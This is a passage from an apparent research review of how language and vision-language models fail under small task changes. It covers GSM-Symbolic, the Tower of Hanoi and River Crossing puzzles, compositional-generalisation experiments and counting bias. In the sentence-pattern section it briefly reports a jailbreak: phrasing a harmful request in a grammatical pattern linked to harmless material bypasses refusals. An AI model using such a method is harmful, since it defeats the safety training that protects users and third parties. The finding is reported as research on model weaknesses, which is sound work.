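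| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

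Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The drops in the second column are weak evidence for this. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the statistical test because it treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores.

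Phi-3.5-mini shows why this matters. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points. The average of 50 new scores is precise to about half a point, so the drop looks enormous, at roughly 12 standard errors. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, and its own standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12}{100}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}.$$

Once this is included, the drop is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions.

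They also point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the typical altered set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If these happened to have slightly easier numbers than the altered versions, most models would score lower on the altered ones.

Chance alone could explain the variation between sets. A model with an 82% chance of solving each question would vary by about 3.8 points between sets of 100, and Phi-3.5-mini varied by 3.4. A student who had fully mastered the method would not vary this much, but would also score higher than 82%, so the spread adds little to what the average already shows.

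### Irrelevant clauses

Chance cannot explain the accuracy drops in the last column of the table. Accuracy fell by 19 points for o1-preview and by about 66 for Phi-3.5-mini. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

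The irrelevant clause may mislead models because it resembles clauses that usually call for a calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training examples led the models to turn such statements into operations, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. Ignorance of the method is an unlikely cause. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked solutions to the same question in the prompt, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, models such as Phi-3 barely improved, though some weaker models improved considerably.

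Some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer, $60, ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the items kept and answered $39. People usually mention a condition because it matters, so a human reader might do the same. The error is harder to justify in a problem that gives current prices and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview used last year's prices to calculate what the customer owed.

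These results are two years old, and people still cite them as evidence about language models in general. In the blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which tested 2026 models, the writer complained of having seen no follow-up that explicitly showed the failures were gone. The June 2026 riddle study found that small alterations still caused large drops in accuracy, but it did not test models in extended reasoning modes.

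### Longer puzzles

The clauses that Mirzadeh and colleagues added also made the problems longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested length more directly, with four kinds of puzzle that keep the same rules at every size. They compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, and made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people.

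On small puzzles, the ordinary models were at least as accurate as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were more accurate on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both groups fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that reasoning models reach the same basic limits as ordinary ones, but on larger puzzles.

A collapse of this kind does not require any change in how well a model reasons. Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, asks the solver to move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

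$$q^{\,2^N-1}.$$

The next table assumes that the model gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

By the same calculation, a model could be perfectly calibrated at 99.9% confidence on each move and still be badly overconfident about a ten-disk solution if it had the same confidence in the whole answer. Shojaee and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show whether models make this mistake.

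Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by errors accumulating over many moves. In this puzzle, the solver ferries pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone in a group the rules forbid. Small versions have short solutions, yet models failed on some of them while completing Tower of Hanoi solutions with many more moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would complete an 11-move solution about 99% of the time, so the models must have been much less reliable on each River Crossing move. One possible reason is that explanations and solutions of Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, while larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer.

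*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, criticises the experiment itself. One objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, because a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. A model that recognised this would still score zero.

The second objection is that a model could know the method and still reach its output limit before finishing. The shortest solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, and even at five tokens per move, listing them would take more than 160,000 tokens. The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of answer, to separate knowing an algorithm from carrying it out. For example, a model could avoid the output limit by writing a short program that generates the moves. For Tower of Hanoi, however, this would be weak evidence of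 reasoning, because the standard program appears in many textbooks.

These objections account for the failures on unsolvable puzzles and on puzzles whose answers exceeded the output limit, but not for failures on small, solvable puzzles whose answers fit easily. They also do not undermine the finding that reasoning models help most on medium-sized puzzles. They do mean that a score of zero on a large puzzle does not necessarily show a limit on reasoning. The *Comment* also points out that a long solution is not necessarily hard to find, which fits the contrast between Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

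Output limits still complicate newer tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave seven open reasoning models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, lists of logical conditions and asked whether all the conditions in a list could be true at once. One model, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often exceeded the output limit even on medium-sized problems, and the test counted these answers as wrong. However, a model cannot score well simply by answering "yes" most of the time, because each "yes" must include an assignment that satisfies every condition.

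### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

A shortcut can make a model fail even when a problem has no added length or irrelevant text. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found a shortcut based on grammar.

The article's example is the question "Where is Paris located?" If questions about countries in the training data often have this sequence of parts of speech, a model can learn to link the sequence itself with countries. It might then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but is nonsense.

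To test this, the researchers trained models on artificial data in which each subject area had only one sentence pattern. Two rules fit such data equally well: one uses the meaning of the question and the other relies on its grammatical pattern. Because both give the right answer to every training question, the training loss cannot favour one over the other. They give different answers only when a test separates pattern from meaning:

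| Test question | A model that uses meaning | A model that uses the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern, sensible words | Right answer | Right answer |
| Familiar pattern, nonsense words | No answer | The usual answer |
| New pattern, same meaning | Right answer | Often fails |

The models often kept giving the original answer after the researchers replaced words with opposites or random words, and they often failed when the researchers asked the same question in a new sentence pattern. The researchers also found that the shortcut significantly lowered the performance of existing models such as GPT-4 and Llama.

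The new-pattern test matters most because the model fails on a question that is clear but has new grammar. A model might answer "France" because of the word "Paris" alone, or reasonably guess what a garbled question was meant to ask, but neither would explain this failure. The artificial data is an extreme case, since real text expresses questions about countries in many ways. The researchers had not yet studied reasoning models, and the article does not report the models' confidence.

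The shortcut can also weaken safety training. The researchers could get the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse by phrasing the request in a pattern the model associated with harmless material.

Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar weakness using medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which became the correct choice, and accuracy fell. A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the new option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, while one that relies on familiar links between symptoms and options may choose the next best match. But the change also makes the question harder because the model must now reject every specific option. A useful control would replace a wrong option with "none of the other answers". If accuracy stayed high, the unfamiliar wording alone could not explain the drop.

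### Telling the causes apart

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "robustness issue" for performance that seems adequate but changes with small variations in a task. The term describes a symptom that can have different causes. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
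|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Write equally hard problems after training has ended | Accuracy falls on the new problems |
| Shortcut | Separate the suspected cue from the meaning | Answers follow the cue |
| Distraction | Add irrelevant text without adding steps | Accuracy falls although the solution is the same |
| Accumulated errors | Add more steps of the same kind | The error rate per step stays constant |

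In the first test, researchers can't easily guarantee that the new problems are as hard as the originals. If they are harder, accuracy will fall even if the model memorised nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure on the variant with Alice and Bob fits memorisation, but the variant may also have been harder to interpret. Researchers can compare the difficulty of the two versions by testing models released before either became public. If those models score about equally on both, a large gap in a newer model is better evidence of leakage.

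The original Alice problem needs only one addition, so accumulated errors cannot explain much of the failure on it. Nor can memorised answers easily explain why the same model succeeds with one set of numbers and fails with another when both are new to it. Models may have used a shortcut, since the most common wrong answer was the number of sisters in the text. The irrelevant number of brothers may also have interfered. Changing that number while keeping the number of sisters and the word order fixed would test this directly. In the colleague puzzle, however, the only number that changed was one the model needed, so a change in the distracting material cannot explain those swings.

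GSM-Symbolic separates distraction from length fairly well, because an irrelevant clause adds text but no necessary calculation. For o1-preview, one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more than two relevant ones did. The effect of the relevant clauses is harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues started with a version of the problems that had one clause removed, then added clauses one at a time. With each addition, Phi-3.5-mini kept 94%, then 79%, then 69% of its accuracy at the previous length. If errors had accumulated at a constant rate, these percentages would have been about equal. But Mirzadeh and colleagues note that a clause does not always add exactly one step, and the later clauses may have required more work.

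They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It improved slightly on new problems of that length but got worse on problems with two added clauses. This experiment doesn't show whether the same happens in models trained from scratch, where researchers know every length in the training data.

The 2026 study of logical conditions separates distraction from reasoning difficulty more precisely. In each problem, some conditions determine whether a solution exists and others only make the list longer, and the researchers can vary the number of each separately. If accuracy falls when only the extra conditions increase, the added material is the cause. If it falls when only the deciding conditions increase, either the reasoning has become too hard or the model has had more chances to make a mistake. Recording the position of the first wrong step would help distinguish these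 two explanations. A constant risk of error per step would suggest accumulated errors, while a risk that rises with problem size, even at the first step, would suggest that the model has trouble finding the solution at all.

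## What do experiments with fully known training data show?

A small language model whose training data is fully controlled can learn several operations perfectly and still fail on a new combination of them. Models do much better when their training covers many combinations and they work through a problem one step at a time. Even then, they struggle with problems longer than those in training, but solving each part in isolation helps a lot. The experiments in this section measured accuracy or examined the models' internal workings, so they do not show how confident the models were when they failed.

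Researchers who train a model from scratch can be sure that a combination they withheld is new to it. They can also make every part of the combinations equally common in the training data, so that rarity does not confound the result.

Experiments with fully known training data are less realistic. A model trained only on strings of letters lacks the related knowledge that a model gets from ordinary text, so concluding that models with broader training would fail in the same way requires a separate argument.

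### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. Its problems consist of a string of letters and a list of operations to apply in order. Operation F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. The model writes the intermediate string before its answer, as in this training example:

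$$\text{APPL}\;\xrightarrow{\;F1\;}\;\text{NCCY}\;\xrightarrow{\;F2\;}\;\text{CCYN}$$

One experiment used two operations, F1 and F2, which can be applied in four two-step sequences. Models trained on F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, and then had to solve F1–F1. They had seen F1 in both positions, but never twice in the same problem. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the 26-letter alphabet, so the correct working for APPL is NCCY and then APPL again.

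The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct answer only 0.01% of the time. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models copied the most similar training sequence, F1–F2, which would turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The working looks fluent, but the last step does not follow the instructions.

Models trained only on F1–F2 and tested on F2–F1 did the opposite, always giving the right answer with the wrong working. The order of these two operations does not affect the result, so a model can ignore the new order and still reach CCYN. Grading only the answers would have suggested perfect generalisation. To test operations whose order matters, the researchers added F3, which reverses the string. F2 and then F3 turns APPL into ALPP, while F3 and then F2 gives PPAL. Models trained on one of these orders scored 0% on the other, for both working and answers.

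However, when a model is trained on a single sequence, every example contains the same two labels. Training doesn't require the model to learn what either label means, so its failure when the labels swap places is unsurprising. The experiment with three of the four sequences is a fairer test of recombination.

The next table gives the share of problems on which models got both the working and the answer right.

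| What changed after training | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% |
| One of the operations is new | 0% |
| All of the operations are new | 0% |
| Known letters in a new order | 0% |
| Three or five letters instead of four | 0% |

We can learn little about the models from the two rows with new operations, because the training data doesn't show what a new label does. The results on length are more informative. Models trained on four-letter strings tended to add or drop letters, which kept their working at the usual length. Training on text grouped into segments of varying effective length improved the results, but padding every example to one fixed length did not.

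Zhao and colleagues also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as the changes became more frequent, and insertions lowered it the most. Changes to the letters and operation labels reduced accuracy more than changes elsewhere. But the model cannot recover a deleted letter, so some of this drop was unavoidable if the original answer still counted as correct.

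Fine-tuning on examples of the missing sequence quickly repaired the failures on new operations, even when those examples amounted to only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see this as further evidence that models rely on patterns close to their training data. It could also mean that a model already had nearly everything it needed and lacked only evidence that the labels could be combined freely. Fine-tuning on one missing combination and testing on another could distinguish these explanations, but the experiment would need more than two operations. With new strings of letters, fine-tuning worked when the examples were close to the test strings, but hardly helped when they differed by three edits.

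Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a mathematical bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here R_test is the expected loss on the test distribution, R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. If the test contains only combinations missing from training, the distributions do not overlap and Δ = 1. The upper bound on the loss is then 2B or slightly more, which always holds because no loss can exceed B. The bound is therefore compatible with both complete failure and perfect success on new combinations.

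### Do larger models do better?

Small models trained on letter strings might fail for reasons that do not apply to large ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found much the same pattern at every size. They then took two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which had given random answers to the letter-string problems, and fine-tuned them on problems with two operations.

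| Test after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09% | 0.22% |

These results answer the objection about size, but not the one about narrow training. The models failed even on problems with one operation, which are easier than the ones they had learned. This suggests that fine-tuning had taught them a fixed two-step routine. The labels F1 and F2 also had no useful meaning outside the fine-tuning data, so the models could not draw on what they had learned about alphabets and ciphers in pretraining. Explaining the operations in words would give them a chance to use that knowledge.

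Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their environment may miss much of the variety of natural language.

### New maps and longer routes

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a less uniform pattern in tests that asked language models to find the shortest path across a map. This task suits the study of recombination because every stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path between its two ends, so a model could build a long route from short ones.

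The models transferred well to maps they had not seen in training, but consistently failed when the routes became longer. Tong and colleagues attribute the failures to "recursive instability", meaning trouble in applying the procedure repeatedly. Memorised routes would be of little use on a new map, so the models had evidently learned something about finding paths, though it did not carry over to longer routes.

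Tong and colleagues also separated the effects of training data, reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering. The coverage of the training data determined the limits of what a model could do. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend those limits. Extra computation improved performance, but the models still failed on longer routes.

### Coverage and disguised repeats

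In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied how much coverage a model needs. They trained small models on sequences of two to six operations, using two sets of operations. One set had six random substitutions, each replacing every symbol with another. The other had six ordinary string functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. They trained some models only on final answers and others also on the result of each step.

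On new sequences of random substitutions, the answer-only models scored 0%, even with just two operations, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. DataAlchemy's models also wrote out their steps, but they failed on the one sequence of two operations they had not practised.

The number of combinations in training may explain the difference. With six operations, the models of Pruthi and colleagues trained on at least two dozen sequences of length two, while the DataAlchemy models trained on three. Three sequences are easy to learn as separate routines, but with more sequences it becomes more efficient to learn each operation once and apply it wherever its label appears. The studies also differ in their operations and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

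Answer-only models sometimes seemed to generalise well on the ordinary string functions. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to different sequences of functions that give the same output. For instance, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the most common letter and then sorting. A model that has learned the first sequence can get the second right without combining functions in a new way.

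To measure this effect, they grouped sequences whose outputs agreed on more than a fixed share of random inputs, then compared test sequences from groups that also appeared in training with those from groups that did not.

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no shared groups | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The answer-only models appear to get 84% of new functions right if sequences count as different whenever they agree on less than 95% of inputs, but they get 4% right when nearly all overlap is removed. Overlap also explains DataAlchemy's perfect answers when F1 and F2 were swapped, since both orders compute the same function.

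Pruthi and colleagues also varied how often each operation appeared in each position. For sequences of length k, they measured the difference between training and test as

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i P_{\text{test}}(T_j=i)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j=i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j=i)},$$

where T_j is the operation in position j. Suppose sorting comes first in 10% of training sequences and filtering in the other 90%, and the test reverses these shares. The first position then contributes 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 to the sum. It would contribute zero if the shares were equal, and the measure becomes infinite if the test puts an operation in a position where training never did.

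Accuracy fell steadily as this difference grew, in both step-by-step and answer-only models. Changing which operations followed each other also lowered accuracy, but the models did well on the random substitutions unless coverage was extremely poor. When the number of operations changed, step-by-step models did well only near the lengths they had trained on. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shift in positions and pairs that comes with a change in length.

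They found a related effect in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, including different programs that solved the same problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same problem, but only a little when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The researchers could not control many of the ways the programs varied, and they do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

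### Learning a rule instead of a list

Varied data can also change the kind of solution a model learns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models on patterns such as ABB and ABA. A model shown the example "dog cat cat" (ABB) should complete "sun map" with "map", and a model shown "dog cat dog" (ABA) should complete it with "sun".

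A model could solve this with an internal code for each symbol's role, A or B, that works for any symbol. To look for such a code, Li and Webb recorded the average activity at the third symbol of ABA and ABB examples. They then replaced one pattern's average with the other's and checked whether the model switched to the other pattern's answer. They call the share of successful switches the flip rate.

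| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 symbols, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 symbols, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 symbols, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more symbols, 2 rules | close to 100% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy, so the results show that models could perform about equally well while using very different methods. The flip rate also depended on the number of training examples. It was close to zero with 200 examples, when the models did not generalise at all, and reached 100% with 100,000.

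Another experiment shows why a model's method matters under distribution shift. Li and Webb made some symbols appear only as A and others only as B, so that a model could memorize each symbol's role. When every symbol had a fixed role, accuracy on ordinary test items stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell to almost zero. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, models trained on 100 symbols failed, while models with a larger vocabulary still did well. A larger vocabulary means more roles to memorize but doesn't make the rule more complicated.

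A model's solution can change even after its accuracy levels off. With 50 or 100 symbols, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued long past that point. The role code also doesn't require attention, the mechanism language models use to relate tokens to each other, since it emerged in a plain multilayer perceptron, which lacks that mechanism.

### Why seeing less can help

Training a model on step-by-step solutions gives it useful intermediate results, but also more text in which to find shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same worked solutions. The problems were nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit of each result kept. In this example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

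One model kept all its earlier working in context as it wrote each step. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each sub-problem and passed only the answer back. Both used the same six-layer network. The table compares them on problems whose working was up to five times as long as the longest in training, and on problems whose working was longer than that.

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Full context | Isolated sub-problems |
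|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

With ten possible answers, an accuracy of about 10% is no better than guessing. The recursive model remained accurate on long problems because they still consist mostly of familiar sub-problems. It did worse on the longest problems, where some sub-problems were longer than any in training.

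The full-context model could have learned the same method. Yang and colleagues prove that a network with access to all the working can imitate a recursive model with little overhead. They argue that it fails to because learning favours simple rules. Suppose the task is to recognise a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and training covers every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits all the training data and may be shorter than one that compares the lengths of the blocks, but the list wrongly rejects 000111.

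A standard result explains why this preference is reasonable within the training distribution. If a rule takes ℓ bits to describe and gets all n training examples right, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on that distribution is at most

$$\frac{\ell\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.7% for a rule of 1,000 bits and 1.4% for a rule of 2,000 bits. If the shorter rule is a shortcut and the longer one is the intended method, the shortcut has the better guarantee, but neither guarantee extends to other distributions.

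To test whether models rely on such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues added a cue to the working that always matched the answer during training. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation equaled the final answer. At test time, they broke the link between cue and answer. Across six kinds of cue, the full-context model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%. Its errors were systematic, with 70% to 99% of its answers matching the cue.

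The recursive model stayed between 86.0% and 99.7% accurate, but it had no access to the cue. This shows that isolation works when the designer knows which information is irrelevant. A perfectly reliable cue is also an extreme case, since training would favor a cue less if it sometimes failed.

Simple associations can be useful as well as misleading. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that several people live in Lisbon and speak Portuguese, and then that Maria lives in Lisbon. If the model predicts that Maria speaks Portuguese, it is probably right. But if those people all happened to own parrots, the model may also predict that Maria owns one, which would be a hallucination.

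Valid and unfounded conclusions can both come from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model links facts that occur together whether or not one is a reason for the other. Experiments on five language models support this account. In a simplified one-layer model, gradient descent favours weights with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). This lets the model learn a link from few examples, but gives it no way to distinguish a real connection from a coincidence.

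### Does reinforcement learning teach models to combine skills?

Most studies of this question start from a pretrained model, so the researchers know only the last stage of its training. *OMEGA* (2025) is a set of mathematics tests with problems built from 40 templates that control which skills each problem needs. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 of these problems at a time and tested three kinds of generalisation.

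Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to harder problems of the same type. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty levels used in training and reached 83% at higher levels. But on the hardest problems about greatest common divisors, accuracy stayed at 3%, whether training covered two difficulty levels or four.

For compositional generalisation, the model practised two skills separately, such as finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

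$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1)\quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4),$$

for which the answer is x² + 1. Training improved the separate skills, but usually added less than six percentage points on the combined problems. In follow-up tests, closely related skills gave gains of 7.5 to 15 points.

Some of the separate skills remained weak, which makes the combined results harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on rotating polygons, but only from 6% to 16% on matching patterns of letters. If a combined problem required one success at each skill, and those successes were independent, a model that combined the skills perfectly would still solve only about 11% of such problems.

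Transformative generalisation requires abandoning a practised method for a new one. After training on polynomials that factor easily, the model had to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns this into u² − 4u − 32 = 0, where u = t⁵. Accuracy on problems of this kind often stayed at 0%. On one set of matrix problems, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%, possibly because it reinforced the familiar method.

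Yuan and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). According to its subtitle, language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning "by composing old ones". According to *Select and Improve* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

The two studies test different kinds of combination. In f(g(x)), the output of one function becomes the input of the next, so the order of steps is given. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying two skills in sequence. Their model had to work out how common divisors apply to polynomials, which neither practised skill covers. It also trained without any combined problems, which other studies suggest matters a great deal.

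*Select and Improve* tested the effect of such examples with chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's results on chains of three to five parts when the model had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, its results did not improve, although it could already solve the separate parts. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, so basic skills may not always be enough for a model to start learning to combine them.

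*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit on mathematics problems. It compares models trained on ordinary problems with models also trained on problems joined in pairs, and tests both on chains of three problems. The figures are average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Without joined problems | With joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
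| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models had practised joining problems, so only the longer chain was new. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

The shape of a combination can matter as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can reach 10 as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5), which splits the work evenly, or 8 as 2 + (3 × (7 − 5)), which nests each step inside the right-hand side of the last. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produced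 expressions with new shapes, so they were reusing smaller calculations. But they learned the evenly split expressions first and remained less reliable on the right-nested ones, even among expressions of the same depth.

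## Do models that read or make images fail in the same way?

Models that read images often give the usual answer when a picture contradicts it, much as language models do with altered riddles. One test of 2025 models found that their confidence in such answers was very high. Image generators sometimes fall back on common pictures too, but they also make a different kind of mistake, in which every part of a picture looks familiar but the whole is wrong. Most of the evidence on generators comes from small models, and it is less clear what confidence means for a picture than for an answer.

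### Five-legged dogs

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on pictures of familiar things with one feature changed. For example, they added a fifth leg to dogs or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count the legs or stripes. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average accuracy on the main test and the results for GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

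| Task | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Average | 17.1% | 30.7% |

Excluding the illusions lowers the five models' average further, to 11.4% on the other six tasks. The illusions have only two possible answers and include as many unaltered pictures as altered ones.

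About 76% of all answers were the usual ones. For animal legs, 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's normal number. A model that was just bad at counting would sometimes answer three or six for a five-legged dog.

A model's expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks in each cell follows a pattern, except in one cell. The models could not have memorised these grids, yet 56% of their wrong answers gave the number that would have fitted the pattern.

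Scores for 2026 models are scarce. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro and 68.3% for Seed 2.1 Turbo on a test with the same name. These second-hand scores suggest a large improvement, though the test conditions may differ. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), which tests general counting, reports November scores of 92.8% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 92.3% for Gemini 4 Neon, but a model that counts well in general may still miss a fifth leg.

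Vo and colleagues also ran the test five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, asking the models how sure they were of their answers. On average, the two models stated 91% confidence but were right 18% of the time, so they were badly overconfident on these pictures. Even if they had given 100% confidence to every right answer, their confidence in the wrong ones would have averaged about 89%.

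The models were judging answers they had just given, which tends to raise stated confidence, but the effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured is too small to explain a 73-point gap. Repeating the question would not have helped much, because the most common answer to each question made up 93% of the replies, and at least one of five attempts was right on only 27% of the questions.

### Weak perception or strong expectations?

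A model might miscount because it does not detect the extra leg, or because it detects the leg but its learned expectation of four overrides that. Vo and colleagues tried to separate these causes in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. Its image encoder converts a picture into numbers, which a language model with half a billion parameters uses to answer.

The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using the encoder's output. They trained another on the last layer of the language model. They then repeated the experiment with drawings of four or five rectangles, where no number is usual. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in each test.

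| Source of the answer | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although probes still found information about the fifth leg in its last layer. This suggests that the model mainly failed to use the information. But it also did poorly on rectangles, so an expectation about animals cannot explain all of its errors. The probes also had the advantage of training on about 5,600 labelled pictures, and they may have partly relied on editing traces left by the image generator that added the extra legs.

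Another experiment points to both causes. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the pictures in the main test, the share of usual answers fell by 41 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that changed must still have been wrong. Removing the backgrounds weakened the models' expectation of the usual answer and exposed ordinary counting errors.

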